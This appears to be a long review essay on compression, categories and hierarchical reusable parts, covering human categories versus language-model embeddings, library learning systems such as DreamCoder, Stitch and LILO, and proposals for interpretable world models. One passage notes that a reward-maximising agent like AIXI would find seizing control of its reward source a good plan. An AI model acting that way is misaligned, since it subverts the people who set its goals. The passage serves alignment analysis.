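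Five experiments with 1,964 participants tested this theory. People preferred more compressed causal claims when the compression lost no information. When it did lose information, they were more willing to accept the loss if it didn't affect the decision at hand. The pattern was similar whether a claim merged several values of a cause or left out a background condition.

The experiments concern explicit judgements about causal claims, which may differ from what people store in memory. But a memory experiment by Bates, Lerch and colleagues (2019) suggests the same conclusion. Participants learned to sort drawings of plants by one feature, such as leaf width, while another, such as leaf angle, was irrelevant. In a memory task, their responses became relatively more sensitive to the feature that mattered for sorting.

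### Are human categories inefficient?

*From Tokens to Thoughts* (Shani, Soffer and colleagues, 2025) seems to reach the opposite conclusion to the colour study. The researchers took 1,049 items in 34 categories, such as furniture and birds, from three psychological studies of the 1970s in which people rated how typical each item was of its category. They compared these categories with the embeddings of more than 40 language models. An embedding is the list of numbers a model uses to represent a word.

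The researchers first sorted the items into clusters of similar embeddings and compared the clusters with the human categories. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the models averaged about 0.45 with their input embeddings and reached about 0.55 with the embeddings from their best layer. An appendix lists much lower scores for the input embeddings, mostly below 0.15, so the strength of the agreement is uncertain. Size helped little in English, where BERT-large, with 340 million weights, matched or beat models a hundred times larger.

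The models did worse on typicality. People consider a robin a more typical bird than a penguin, so Shani and colleagues checked whether the embedding of "bird" was closer to that of "robin" than to that of "penguin". For most models, the correlation between embedding similarity and human typicality ratings was below 0.2. Word2Vec, a much simpler method from 2013, reached 0.35 to 0.44. This shows that typicality is hard to read from the distance between two embeddings, but a model might still represent it in another way or answer questions about it correctly.

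Shani and colleagues scored each set of categories by adding the number of bits a category label carries about an item's identity to the average squared distance between an item's embedding and the centre of its category. A lower total counts as more efficient. The models' clusters had lower totals than the human categories at every number of clusters tested. They conclude that models favour statistical compression, while people keep "inefficient" categories that preserve more meaning.

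The comparison gives the models a large advantage. The clusters come from k-means, which searches for groups with small squared distances. People did not form their categories to be compact in a model's embedding space, which is the only kind of space where the items have positions. We should therefore expect the clusters to score better even if the human categories were excellent for human purposes.

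For example, suppose a model places the four mushrooms on a line at 0, 1, 10 and 11, and that the ones at 0 and 10 are safe. The most compact pairs are {0, 1} and {10, 11}, with an average squared distance of 0.25 from their centres. Grouping the mushrooms by safety gives {0, 10} and {1, 11}, with an average of 25. Both groupings use one bit per label, so the compact one scores far better. But each compact pair contains one safe mushroom and one unsafe one, so knowing which pair a mushroom belongs to doesn't help predict whether it is safe.

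| Human categories | What a label should preserve | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour names | how colours look | a theoretical limit and shifted versions of each language | close to the limit, and usually better than every shifted version |
| Kinship terms | exactly which relative the speaker means | a theoretical limit | on the limit, given an ideal listener |
| Causal claims | whatever affects a decision | more detailed claims | people accept the loss of irrelevant detail |
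| Furniture, birds and others | closeness in a model's embeddings | clusters of the same embeddings | less compact than the clusters |

Human categories can be near-optimal for conveying how colours look but inefficient for summarising a model's embeddings. These two results are compatible because they rest on different definitions of what a category should preserve. Shani and colleagues say they had no outside measure of relevance and used closeness within the embeddings instead.

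The efficiency score also measures something different from how well a model compresses text. Among 13 models, it had no significant correlation with scores on MMLU, the set of exam-style questions on which bits per character predicted performance well. A model can predict text well without representing the words for all pieces of furniture close together.

Neither study settles whether everyday categories are efficient for what people need to know. The colour study assumes that speakers want to convey how a colour looks, but someone buying fruit may care more about whether it is ripe. Shani and colleagues suggest that the apparent inefficiency of human categories supports flexible reasoning, but did not measure how well people reason with those categories. Both studies leave out the bits needed to define the categories, so neither tests whether people choose the shortest total description.

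A more direct test would use many questions that people ask about the 1,049 items, such as whether something is heavy, edible or dangerous. Researchers could then measure how many bits each category label saves in recording the answers. To compare the human categories fairly with the models' clusters, they would give both the same number of labels and count the length of their definitions.

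## Can compression discover a hierarchy of reusable parts?

So far every category has been on a single level, but much of what people know has more layers. A forest contains oaks, and an oak contains leaves. A learner can save more bits by storing each part once and reusing it in larger things, and a person could then inspect the parts one at a time. The essay on modular induction, posted on the forum LessWrong in December 2025, is about finding a world model of this kind. Its first scheme works in a toy world where objects repeat exactly.

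### Ten beehives

The toy world is the Game of Life, which the mathematician John Conway devised in 1970. It is a grid of square cells, each live or dead. At every step, a live cell survives if two or three of its eight neighbours are live, and a dead cell comes alive if exactly three are. All other cells are dead at the next step. Some patterns, called still lifes, never change. One is the beehive, a ring of six live cells in a box four cells wide and three high. The scheme handles only still lifes, so it describes the state of the world but not the rules by which it changes.

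Suppose a 64-by-64 grid contains ten beehives, all lying the same way, and nothing else. The grid has 4,096 (2¹²) cells, so specifying one cell's position takes 12 bits. Each beehive has six live cells, so listing all 60 takes 720 bits.

We could instead store the beehive once as a prototype, which in this scheme is an exact template. Its width and height take 4 bits each, and its picture takes 12, one for each cell in the box, for a total of 20 bits. Each beehive on the grid then becomes a 13-bit pointer to the prototype, with 12 bits for the position and 1 to mark the entry as a beehive rather than a single live cell. The whole grid now takes 20 + (10 × 13) = 150 bits.

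The list could easily take fewer than 720 bits, since its order carries no meaning. A code that didn't record the order would need only about 450 bits for the live cells, but that is still three times as many as the version with a prototype.

Prototypes can also contain pointers to lower prototypes. Suppose the ten beehives form five identical pairs, with the two beehives in opposite corners of a 12-by-12 box. Drawing the pair cell by cell would take 8 bits for the size of the box and 144 for its cells, or 152 in all. Building it from the beehive prototype takes 8 bits for the size and 9 for each of the two pointers, or 26 in all. Entries on the grid now need a 2-bit label, because they can be cells, beehives or pairs.

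| Description | Prototypes | Entries on the grid | Total bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live cells only | 0 | 60 × 12 = 720 | 720 |
| Beehives | 20 | 10 × 13 = 130 | 150 |
| Beehives and pairs of beehives | 20 + 26 = 46 | 5 × 14 = 70 | 116 |

The second level is worth having only if the pair is common enough. With two pairs and six separate beehives, the total would be 46 + (8 × 14) = 158 bits, which is more than using beehives alone. With three pairs and four separate beehives, it would be 144 bits.

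Very small patterns are not worth storing as prototypes. Listing a single live cell takes 12 bits and a pointer takes 13, so a one-cell prototype lengthens the description however often we use it. Splitting the beehive into parts does not shorten the description either. Its top and bottom rows contain the same two adjacent live cells, but a prototype for those cells takes 10 bits and the two pointers take another 18, while the picture of the entire beehive takes 12. The essay assumes that two by two is the smallest size worth storing. The exact limit depends on how many bits the format uses for sizes, positions and labels.

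At the top of the hierarchy, the whole grid is a prototype with one instance. To find the best hierarchy, a program goes through every description in this format that reproduces the grid and keeps the shortest. A finite grid has a finite number of these descriptions, so the search is guaranteed to finish, unlike a search for the grid's Kolmogorov complexity, but it could take an impractically long time.

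### Where exact repetition fails

The scheme works less well when the copies differ. If five of the ten beehives stood upright, the format would need a second prototype and 2-bit labels, or 40 + 140 = 180 bits in total. That is still short, but the description doesn't record that the two prototypes are the same shape turned sideways. Another still life, the beehive with a tail, comes in four versions even with the beehive's orientation fixed, and each needs its own prototype. We could add rotation and reflection to the format, but then we would have told the program which shapes count as alike.

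The members of some categories have no shape in common. A "spaceship" in the Game of Life is any pattern that travels across the grid and returns to its original form. The smallest, the glider, has five live cells and moves one cell diagonally every four steps. Other spaceships look quite different. They belong together because of how they behave over time, which a picture of a single moment doesn't show.

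Corrections can handle small differences. A beehive with a stray live cell beside it takes one pointer plus about 13 bits for the extra cell. But two oaks have no atomic layout in common, so the corrections that turn one into the other would be about as long as a full description of the second tree. An exact search might find the DNA and other molecules that recur in oak cells, which would give it categories for molecules but not for trees. The essay's later schemes look for looser kinds of similarity than exact copies, and they fail for other reasons.

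Exact copies can also be misleading. *SkillZip* (2026) compresses the written instructions that AI agents keep for themselves, and compares its approach with older compressors such as SEQUITUR and Re-Pair, which replace repeated sequences with rules. SkillZip does not always merge two identical instructions, because they may apply under incompatible conditions. It also keeps any instruction the agent still needs, even if it occurs only once.

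### Functions with blanks

Computer programs can reuse a part without repeating it exactly. A function can have blanks, called arguments, that a programmer fills in differently each time. For example, one function that takes the number of sides and their length can draw any regular polygon, such as a triangle or an octagon. Library learning is the automatic search for such functions. It usually adds a function if doing so reduces the total length of the library and the programs, which is the rule we applied to the beehives.

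*Top-Down Synthesis for Library Learning* (Bowers, Olausson and colleagues, 2022) gives an example with three short programs. The first calculates 3 + (2 + 4) × 2, the second calculates 3 + 4 × (3 + x) for every x in a list, and the third calculates 2 × (3 + x × (2 + 1)). All three contain the pattern 3 + a × b, with different expressions in place of a and b. A function for this pattern replaces three symbols (the plus sign, the 3 and the multiplication sign) with one name, which saves two symbols per use and six in total. Its definition takes five symbols, so the net saving is one. A longer pattern would save more per use but would fit in fewer places.

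The program Stitch starts with a blank function and fills it in piece by piece. Each new piece can never increase the number of places where the function fits, so Stitch can calculate the most any completed version could save, and abandon the partial function if another function already saves more. Stitch ran 1,000 to 10,000 times faster than the method in the earlier system DreamCoder and used about a hundredth of the memory, while compressing about as well or better. Running it repeatedly produces a hierarchy, because each new function can use the earlier ones.

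Ellis, Wong and colleagues (2020), in *DreamCoder*, had already shown what such a hierarchy can do. DreamCoder starts with a few basic operations and a set of tasks, many of which consist of example inputs and outputs. It then repeats three steps:

1. It searches for short programs that solve the tasks, with a neural network suggesting which functions to try.
2. It rewrites the solutions in equivalent forms and adds the functions that most reduce the combined length of the library and the solutions.
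3. It trains the network on the solved tasks and on new tasks made by running random programs from the library.

The rewriting in the second step can reveal structure that exact matching would miss. In one example, DreamCoder had solved two tasks, doubling every number in a list and subtracting one from every number. Each solution had about 10¹⁴ rewritings, which DreamCoder stored in a compact form with about a million nodes. Some of these rewritings shared a function, which programmers call "map", that applies any operation to every item of a list. Using this function made both solutions shorter.

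On tasks with lists of numbers, DreamCoder first learned a function that filters a list. It used this function to build one that finds the largest number, then used that to build one that finds the nth largest, and finally sorted lists by taking the largest, second largest and so on. The sorting program makes five function calls but would need 32 if written only in the basic operations. Ellis and colleagues estimate that finding that longer version by brute-force search would take more than 10⁷² years.

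On 108 text-editing problems from a 2017 competition, DreamCoder solved 3.7% within ten minutes before learning and 79.6% afterwards. In another test, it had to find 60 physical laws and mathematical identities from numerical data. It found 93% of them after building functions for adding and multiplying vectors and a general form of the inverse-square law that fits both gravity and electric force.

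Compression seems to have contributed to these results. In tests by Ellis and colleagues, DreamCoder solved more new tasks than versions that stored whole solutions in the library without compressing them. They also report that deeper libraries went with more solved tasks, with a correlation of 0.79, but this is weaker evidence because both tend to increase during training. However, people chose the tasks and the starting operations. The drawing tasks, for instance, included families of polygons and spirals, so there were reusable parts to find.

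### Can people read the parts?

Ellis and colleagues inspected DreamCoder's libraries and describe them as interpretable. Grand, Wong and colleagues (2023) are less confident in *LILO*, noting that reading a library requires knowing both its subject and the lambda calculus, the notation DreamCoder uses for its functions. Compression also doesn't require functions to have meaningful names, and Stitch, for example, numbers them.

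LILO combines Stitch with language models. One model writes programs for the tasks, and Stitch extracts shared functions from them. Another model then uses examples of each function in use to write its name and a short description. In the text-editing tasks, Stitch found that many programs contained the expression "a or e or i or o or u" and stored it as function 42. The language model named it "vowel_regex" (a regex is a pattern for matching text). Later functions could refer to consonants as anything that did not match "vowel_regex".

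Grand and colleagues added the names partly because the language model itself needed them. The table shows the percentage of test tasks that each version solved, averaged over three runs. The scene tasks are questions about arrangements of simple objects.

| System | Text editing | Scenes | Drawing |
|---|---|---|---|
| DreamCoder, with language guidance | 43.9 | 94.5 | 28.5 |
| Language model alone | 76.1 | 88.7 | 32.1 |
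| Language model and unnamed functions | 53.2 | 85.8 | 21.0 |
| Language model and named functions | 62.9 | 88.0 | 21.0 |
| Language model and systematic search, no library | 76.6 | 96.4 | 37.8 |
| LILO (named functions and systematic search) | 77.1 | 96.8 | 49.0 |

Giving the language model a library of unnamed functions made it worse at all three kinds of task. Naming the functions recovered some of the loss in text editing and most of it in scenes, but none in drawing, and the model still did no better than it had without a library. The complete system, LILO, had the best averages. But in scenes, most of its advantage over the language model alone came from systematic search, and in text editing it had hardly any advantage. The library seemed to add much only in drawing, about 11 points, and LILO's results there varied between runs with a standard deviation of 22 points.

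The benefit of the libraries was clearer when Grand and colleagues gave them to a plain search program with no language model. LILO's library raised the program's success rate from 22.0% to 64.3% in text editing, from 29.1% to 92.6% in scenes and from 0.9% to 41.1% in drawing. DreamCoder's library helped less, especially in text editing, where the program reached 41.6%.

Generated labels can also be wrong. LILO named two polygon-drawing functions after their loops and turns, without mentioning polygons. It also described a constant side length as doubling. A reader who trusts a wrong label may be worse off than one who has to work through the code.

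Short code can be hard to read. *Refactoring Codebases through Library Design* (Kovačič, Lee and colleagues, 2025) mentions Perl Golf, a game famous for incomprehensible code, in which programmers write the shortest program they can for a task. The paper's system, Librarian, therefore measures description length by how well a language model predicts the code. Under this measure, a short but cryptic construction can take more bits than a long but familiar one.

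In a small test, four judges compared 19 pairs of rewritten programs. Their preferences agreed better with this measure than with the number of tokens or a standard measure of branching complexity. The result somewhat supports using a description language that already reflects how people write. The judges did not know the scores, but they were all co-authors of the paper, and outside programmers might judge differently.

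### Do the systems reuse what they store?

A function that shortens old solutions may be no use for new problems. Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si (2024), in *Library Learning Doesn't*, examined two systems in which language models collect their own tools for mathematics. One of them, LEGO-Prover, stores lemmas, small proved statements that can serve as steps in longer proofs. It had learned more than 20,000 lemmas and consulted 1,233 of them in its final, successful attempts at problems. Only one lemma appeared word for word in two solutions, and none appeared in three.

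TroVE, the other system, stores Python functions. After 3,201 test questions, it had kept 15 functions and reused two of them in correct solutions, for a total of three reuses. One checks whether a number is prime, and the other checks whether it is a perfect square.

LEGO-Prover and TroVE had both outperformed simpler methods in reported results, but probably for reasons other than reuse. When Berlot-Attwell and colleagues stopped LEGO-Prover from sharing lemmas between problems, it solved only one fewer problem in a sample of 12. TroVE did better without its library in three of four areas of mathematics.

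A follow-up, *LLM Library Learning Fails* (2025), considered a looser kind of reuse, in which a language model might adapt an old lemma instead of copying it. It found signs of this within single proofs. But the lemmas LEGO-Prover had consulted were no more likely to show such signs in two different proofs than similar lemmas it had not consulted.

LEGO-Prover also used about 6 to 14 times as much computing power per attempt as the simpler system. When both used the same amount, its advantage disappeared. *A Compute-Matched Re-Evaluation of TroVE on MATH* (Sesterhenn, Berlot-Attwell and colleagues, 2025) found much the same for TroVE. With 15 attempts per question, the language model scored 24% without a toolbox and 25% with one, even after the researchers fixed an error that had lowered TroVE's score.

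These results are strong evidence that the two systems do not build useful libraries, but weaker evidence against compression. Neither system decides what to keep by measuring the total length of its library and solutions. If they did, they would normally discard a lemma used only once. Berlot-Attwell and colleagues also suspect that the mathematics questions were too varied to share much beyond what Python's standard libraries already provide.

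Librarian does choose its functions by description length, and they are reused more. It rewrote ten collections of programs from coding contests, reducing their description length by 47% on average, and the rewritten programs passed more tests than the originals. It added about ten functions to each collection. These were called about five times each on average, although 38% were used only once. Separately, Kovačič and colleagues added this way of choosing functions to an existing library learner. Its success rate rose from 49.3% to 69.9% on new drawing problems and from 90.2% to 94.7% on problems about dates.

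Kovačič and colleagues did not run Librarian's full method on larger programs because the coding agents they tested on them did poorly. They asked agents from early 2025 to combine several related software projects around a shared library. In the results they list, the code's description length grew to between 1.2 and 9.1 times the original. Some agents wrote and imported a library, then wrote the same functions again instead of using it. Current agents are much stronger, so these results are weak evidence of how they would do.

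How often a system reuses its tools also depends on what counts as reuse. In *VESTA* (2026), an AI agent writes its own tools for statistical analysis. It called 79.5% of them again while working on the same problem, usually to check a revised model against the same data. This saves work but does not show that the tools would help with another problem.

### Reusable behaviour

The same measure of total length can apply to an agent's actions as well as to the code it writes. *SCAFFOLD* (2026) describes agents that operate websites and store useful sequences of actions in a library of skills. The system periodically trims this library to reduce the combined length of the skills and the agents' past successes, written using those skills. This tends to remove skills that are too specialised or that duplicate others.

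In *Skill Reuse as Compression in Agentic RL*, Xu, Feng and colleagues (2026) made compression part of an agent's training. They first translated each successful attempt at a task into a sequence of basic skills, such as exploring a room or picking something up. They then built a dictionary of common phrases of up to four skills, adding a phrase only if it reduced the total number of bits. With five basic skills, a four-skill phrase takes about 11.3 bits to define, and each use then takes about 2.6 bits instead of 9.3. The agent received a higher reward for successes that took fewer phrases to describe.

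They compared this with ordinary training and with a simpler penalty on the number of steps. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved.

| Training | Household tasks in new settings | Cooking | Arithmetic puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for success only | 79.9 | 75.0 | 68.5 |
| Penalty on number of steps | 91.8 | 64.0 | 77.0 |
| Penalty on number of phrases | 93.3 | 81.7 | 80.4 |

The cooking tasks show most clearly how reusable structure differs from shortness. Some recipes called for cooking an ingredient that had already been cooked, and cooking it again burned it. The agent trained to take fewer steps tended to follow the recipe literally, and burned food accounted for 74% of its failures. Rewarding familiar phrases prevented most of the burning. In the household tasks, this reward beat the simple penalty by only two scenes out of 134. Xu and colleagues chose the basic skills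 by hand for each kind of task, so the compressor found only combinations of those skills.

### Parts for tasks still to come

A library learner that compresses past solutions relies on the assumption that future tasks will resemble past ones. In *Prospective Compression in Human Abstraction Learning*, Hernandez Cano, Zareski and colleagues (2026) tested whether people make the same assumption. Sixty participants built black-and-white patterns on a 10-by-10 grid by combining simple shapes, and could save any pattern as a "helper" for later use. With helpers, they needed about four steps per pattern, less than half as many as the basic shapes alone would have required.

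In the first experiment, each new pattern extended an earlier one, so compressing past solutions worked well. Both the participants and a model based on DreamCoder's method chose helpers close to the best available. In the second experiment, the patterns came in groups of four that shared a hidden component. People's helpers shortened the full set of solutions, including those still to come, more than the model's did. This suggests that people noticed how the tasks were generated and saved parts they expected to need.

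The comparison somewhat favours the human participants because Hernandez Cano and colleagues pooled the helpers that people created most often. Pooling removes individual mistakes, so the result describes a group's library better than any one person's. They also did not build a model that predicts future tasks, so they have not shown how people predict them. Even finding the single helper that best compresses known solutions is NP-complete, so no known method can do it efficiently in every case. A learner that prepares for the future also has to estimate which tasks are coming, and it cannot get that estimate from the length of its past solutions.

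## Why is the smallest description not enough?

A short description can still be no help to someone who needs to find one particular thing in it. The essay on modular induction gives the example of someone who wants to find out from an AI's world model how much diamond there is on Earth, or to give the AI a goal about diamonds. With a readable model, they could write a function that takes the state of the world and returns the mass of diamond in it. The model's rules of change would provide a second function, which takes a state and an action and returns the next state. A planner could then try sequences of actions inside the model and choose the one that leads to the most diamond.

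An AI that cared only about diamonds would be deadly, as the essay admits, but the example illustrates a goal about diamonds themselves rather than a stand-in such as photographs of diamonds. By contrast, AIXI, Hutter's mathematical ideal of an agent, combines Solomonoff's predictor with a planner that maximises a reward signal, so taking control of whatever sends the signal would be a good plan for it.

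To write the diamond function, somebody has to find "diamond" in the model. A crude method is to show the AI three diamonds and see which parts of its model respond to all three. But there may be no such part, because the shortest program that predicts the world might track only particles, in whatever format takes the fewest bits. A chemist can define diamond as a particular lattice of carbon atoms, but to use that definition, they would have to work out where the program represents carbon atoms.

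### One prototype for the whole world

The essay's first scheme, for the Game of Life, finds readable parts only when they repeat exactly. Its second scheme allows members of a category to differ. A category has a prototype P, and each instance I has a residual K(I|P), the length of the shortest program that turns P into I. The total cost of a category is

K(P) + Σ (K(I|P) + c),

summed over its instances, where c is the cost of details such as an instance's position. Anything in the world that belongs to no category goes into the record uncompressed.

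Searching for the smallest total description tends to produce a single category with a single member, where both the prototype and the instance are the entire world, W. The residual K(W|W) is tiny because the program only has to copy its input, so the total is about K(W). The essay reports that several attempted repairs all failed.

An imaginary forest of 1,000 oaks illustrates why the collapse happens. Describing what all oaks share takes a million bits. Each tree needs another 30,000 bits for its own details and 20 bits for its position. The trees stand in 500 pairs, and 5,000 of each tree's 30,000 bits describe storm damage shared with the other tree in its pair.

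| What the prototype contains | Prototype | Residuals and positions | Total bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| What all oaks share | 1,000,000 | 30,020,000 | 31,020,000 |
| The same, plus each pair's storm damage | 3,500,000 | 25,020,000 | 28,520,000 |
| The whole forest | 28,520,000 | almost nothing | 28,520,000 |

The description with the tidy prototype in the first row is 2.5 million bits longer because it records every pair's damage twice. Moving the damage into the prototype removes the duplication, but the prototype of an oak then includes the weather history of one forest. After that, the total barely changes however much more detail we move. If we put one tree's missing branch into the prototype, the prototype grows by about as many bits as that tree's residual shrinks.

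Without the storm, the first and last rows would tie at about 31 million bits. In general, the tidy description exceeds K(W) by roughly

K(P|W) + [Σ (K(I|P) + c) − K(W|P)].

The first term is the information in the prototype that we could not work out from the world itself. The bracket is the information that the separate residuals and positions repeat. The modular description is about as short as the smallest one only when both are close to zero, that is, when the prototype contains almost nothing superfluous and the instances have almost nothing in common beyond it.

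"Roughly" allows for some smaller terms that the essay leaves out. We can turn any modular description into one program by joining its pieces end to end, but the program must then include each piece's length so that the computer can separate them. Encoding a length of 30,000 so that the code marks its own end takes about 30 bits, or 30,000 bits for all the trees. This overhead grows with the logarithm of each piece's length. A file with separate pieces would need the same markers, so a fair comparison counts them for both descriptions.

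The two descriptions still differ in length for two reasons. The single program needs instructions for assembling the forest, perhaps a few hundred bits, while the essay's scheme does not count the software that reads its format. But the single program can list the trees from west to east, while the modular format encodes an arbitrary order, which wastes about 8,500 bits for 1,000 trees. The modular description could therefore be a few hundred bits shorter when there are only two or three trees, but not when there are many.

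### Functions with a size limit

The essay's third scheme replaces prototypes with generating functions, which take a string of bits and return an arrangement of atoms. For example, an oak-leaf function with no input might return the average oak leaf, and longer inputs would produce more unusual leaves. The length of the input measures how far a leaf is from typical.

The third scheme keeps categories more focused because one function has to produce every member. Under the second scheme, each instance could have its own program for converting the prototype. A textbook about apples describes their cells and chemistry, so a short program might relate it to the apple prototype, and the textbook could end up in the same category as the apples. Under the third scheme, a function that produced both apples and textbooks would need code for paper and ink, which would make it longer than one for apples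 alone.

To prevent a single function from describing everything, the scheme limits each function's length to some number of bits, θ. It also arranges the functions in a hierarchy, in which each can call any function below it. A function for an oak can call the leaf function, and one for a forest can call the oak function. Each pays only for its own new code and for the inputs it passes down. If Γ₀, Γ₁ and so on are the functions and the top one produces the world, the total cost is

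Σ K(Γᵢ | Γ₀, …, Γᵢ₋₁) + ℓ(W),

where every term in the sum must be below θ, and ℓ(W) is the length of the input from which the top function produces the world.

The essay gives two reasons for the limit. First, it does not restrict what the hierarchy can describe, since many simple functions can together describe a complicated object. Second, people also seem to have such a limit. We can understand roughly how an aeroplane flies in terms of lift and control surfaces, but not by considering the air's effect on the whole plane at once. The essay gives no method for choosing θ.

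### An interpreter in small pieces

The scheme fails because it limits the functions but not their inputs. One of the functions could be an interpreter, which runs its input as a program. The input could then be the shortest program for the whole world, and no other function would be needed.

Suppose an interpreter takes 2,000 bits and θ is 500. The interpreter is too long to be one function, but it could consist of five or six functions that call each other. The total length would be 2,000 + K(W) bits. A tidy hierarchy can't be much shorter than K(W), because adding the software that reads it would turn it into a single program for W. The hierarchy is therefore shorter than the interpreter version only if it wastes less than about 2,000 bits. In our forest, putting the trees in an arbitrary order already wastes 8,500 bits.

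Limiting the length of the inputs would stop this, but the essay's author rejects that limit because some parts of the world may be lumps of strongly interacting material that no one can break into simpler parts. An exact description of such a lump needs a long input. Accepting an approximate copy of the world might avoid the problem, but the author does not know how to formalise that and worries that the errors would fall on important information.

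The alternative is to forbid interpreters. Lowering θ does not rule them out, because an interpreter can be split into smaller pieces. Requiring every function to return an arrangement of atoms was meant to make interpreters harder to build, but atoms can record the steps of a calculation as well as the shape of a leaf. Banning loops that might run forever would exclude a fully general interpreter, but a programmer could still write an interpreter that runs any program for up to some enormous number of steps, and it would cause the same problem.

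The author concludes that modular induction is unsolved and suspects that the answer may involve "throwing away uninteresting detail" instead of compressing everything.

### Is the shortest description already hierarchical?

Thane Ruthenis takes a more hopeful view in *Research Agenda*, a September 2025 plan for building a world model that people can read. Ruthenis argues that the shortest lossless description of our universe already has the structure we want. Programmers try not to write the same thing twice, and a perfect compressor would avoid all such repetition. It would describe what the trees in a forest have in common once, at a higher level, and what forests have in common once, at a level above that.

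Ruthenis's evidence that the universe has this structure comes from how people understand it. We can hold only a few things in mind at once, yet we understand bodies through organs and cells, and economies through companies and industries. Each step is simple given the previous ones. This is good evidence that useful hierarchical models exist, but human models leave out nearly all the detail, so we cannot infer from them what the shortest lossless model looks like.

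A commenter on the modular induction essay makes a similar reply to the collapse into one program. The commenter predicts that the minimal program for the world would do something like call smaller functions repeatedly, since otherwise it would not be the most efficient compression.

But the laws of physics may already account for the repetition. In a toy universe, the laws might take 100 bits to write, the starting state another 100, and specifying a moment up to a trillion steps later 40 more. Those 240 bits form a program that determines everything in the universe at that moment, including any diamonds. A 2,000-bit definition of diamond cannot fit in this program, which produces diamonds when it runs but has no section about them.

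A complicated starting state does not necessarily help. If it consists of billions of random digits, Shannon's limit implies that no description is shorter on average than a list of them. Ruthenis answers that predicting further ahead requires more digits of the starting state, and that some of those digits can be inferred from later structures, such as galaxies or living things. If describing a structure takes fewer bits than can be inferred from it, mentioning it shortens the description. That is true of an unusual starting state, but it cannot be true on average if the digits are random.

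The argument for a hierarchy is stronger if we limit computing time, as with the video of the railway crossing, but the limit has to be strict. One common penalty adds the logarithm of a program's running time to its length, so even 10¹²⁰ steps add only about 399 bits.

### Measuring length in Python

Even a hierarchical description might be in a language nobody understands. *Research Agenda* proposes to solve this by measuring length in a language people can read, such as Python. If Python is a poor language for describing the universe, the compressor may define a better one first and write the model in that. The definition counts towards the total length, so the compressor has to build the new language from Python in as little code as it can. Ruthenis expects the shortest definition to be a chain of simple steps, which people could follow from familiar terms to unfamiliar ones.

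On this view, an opaque neural network would need too long a description, because every weight would have to be listed. Reading the finished model would then be like understanding a huge codebase while learning new physics from a textbook. Ruthenis expects some of the code to be cryptic and overly compact, and hopes practical adjustments can deal with it.

The modular induction essay doubts that a search over Python programs would be much more readable than one over Turing machines. There is good reason for this doubt, because a network can save more bits on a large enough data set than its weights take up, as in the earlier estimate for Chinchilla.

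A description can also use a network without listing its weights if the sender and receiver each train the network as the data arrive, as in Yang and colleagues' experiment. The Python code for this would be short and readable, but the weights it creates as it runs would not be, and we would have to look for "diamond" in those weights.

Ruthenis can reply that a symbolic description would be shorter still. That may be true, but no general method can find the shortest program or confirm that a given one is the shortest. So we cannot assume that looking for the shortest description will rule out networks.

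### One program with parts inside

A single program can have parts. The formula in the essay's second scheme depends only on the length of the program for the world, not on how that program works inside. The program may therefore still have parts after the collapse to one prototype, even though the formula cannot identify them.

Cole Wyeth gives a reason for pessimism in *Glass box learners want to be black box* (2025). A fully compressed object looks like noise, because any remaining pattern would allow further compression. The shortest program for the world would look like noise too. If we could compress it by much more than the length of a short decompressor, the compressed version plus the decompressor would be a shorter program.

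A program that looks like noise can still have modules, since it can contain a hundred different functions without repeating any of them. But compressing a program to its smallest size removes the redundancy that helps people read code, such as descriptive names, comments and familiar ways of writing things.

Compression can also tie unrelated parts together. Suppose the functions for oak bark and birdsong happen to contain the same 40-bit passage, and a jump from one function to the other takes 30 bits. The shortest program saves 10 bits by replacing one copy of the passage with the jump. Editing the bark function may then change the birdsong. The program still has functions and reuses code, but its parts no longer match separate things in the world.

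So a single program can be modular inside, but minimising its length does not guarantee that people can use the modules. It also does not account for how much somebody has to read to answer one question, which Eisenstat's theory of condensation addresses. With the tidy prototype of an oak, answering a question about one tree requires reading about a million bits for the prototype and 30,000 for the tree. With the shortest program, it might require running all 28.5 million bits.

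A commenter on Ruthenis's agenda raises a different objection, based on a 2006 theorem by Shane Legg. Any predictor that can learn every sequence up to a certain complexity must be about that complex itself. Putnam's argument against computable universal predictors helps explain why. A program that generates a sequence the predictor can't learn needs only the predictor's own code plus a few lines, so every predictor fails on some sequence hardly more complex than itself.

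Ruthenis replies that high complexity does not mean "a monolithic, irreducibly complex mess". Wikipedia is far too complex for anyone to hold in mind, but people can still find what they want in it. This answers the objection, since the theorem is about a predictor's total length, not its organisation. But Wikipedia is readable because its editors wanted it to be, and they often repeat information so that each article can be understood on its own.

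Wyeth uses the theorem to question the hope that an elegant algorithm would make AI safe. The code that trains a transformer, the kind of network behind modern language models, is fairly simple, but the trained model is very complicated. In the same way, a short algorithm for intelligence could learn and modify itself until the result looked like noise. One commenter asks whether such an algorithm's source code would contain the fact that tyres are usually black. Code that included every fact of that kind would be enormous. If the system had to learn the fact instead, reading the original code would be little help in finding where it was stored.

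### Can anyone find such a program?

Wyeth also doubts that Ruthenis's plan is practical. It seems to require revolutionizing, or even completely solving, program induction, which is the automatic search for programs that explain data. Researchers in that field have proposed hierarchical representations for decades and already use neural networks to guide their searches, so Wyeth does not see what advantage the new plan would have.

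In one of the papers Wyeth cites, *Cognitive maps are generative programs*, Kryven, Curtis and colleagues (2025) propose that people remember structured places as short programs that generate a layout, rather than storing the layout directly. Their model needed far less memory than unstructured planning methods and predicted people's behaviour better. This supports Ruthenis's view of human world models, but also Wyeth's point that the idea is not new.

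Ruthenis answers that a problem can be hard with one field's tools and easy with another's. Before cars, for example, travelling at 120 kilometres an hour might have seemed to require a revolution in horse-breeding. This example shows that a new approach could work, but not that this one will. When Wyeth pressed for specifics, Ruthenis preferred to give them in private.

The plan also has a circular problem. To learn an abstraction such as "glider" in the Game of Life, a system needs many examples of gliders. But the cells that make up a glider change as it moves across the grid, so the system can hardly collect examples before it knows what to look for. As of September 2025, Ruthenis had only preliminary ideas for collecting the right examples automatically.

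Program induction for world models has made progress, mostly by using language models to write the code. *Synthesizing world models for bilevel planning* (2025) identifies structure and composition as a major advantage of such programs, and the computation needed to search for them as the fundamental difficulty. Modularity can make the search easier. In *PoE-World*, Piriyakulkij, Liang and colleagues (2025) had a language model write many small programs for the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, each covering one rule, such as what happens when the player touches a skull. Their system converts each program's output into probabilities and multiplies these across programs, giving each program a weight. It then discards programs with low weights.

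The resulting modular model had more than 4,000 lines of code. WorldCoder, an earlier system that writes one program for the whole game, produced a model with fewer than 100 lines that let the player fly around the map. On new frames, the modular model correctly predicted 76% of the moving objects' attributes, compared with 58% for WorldCoder's.

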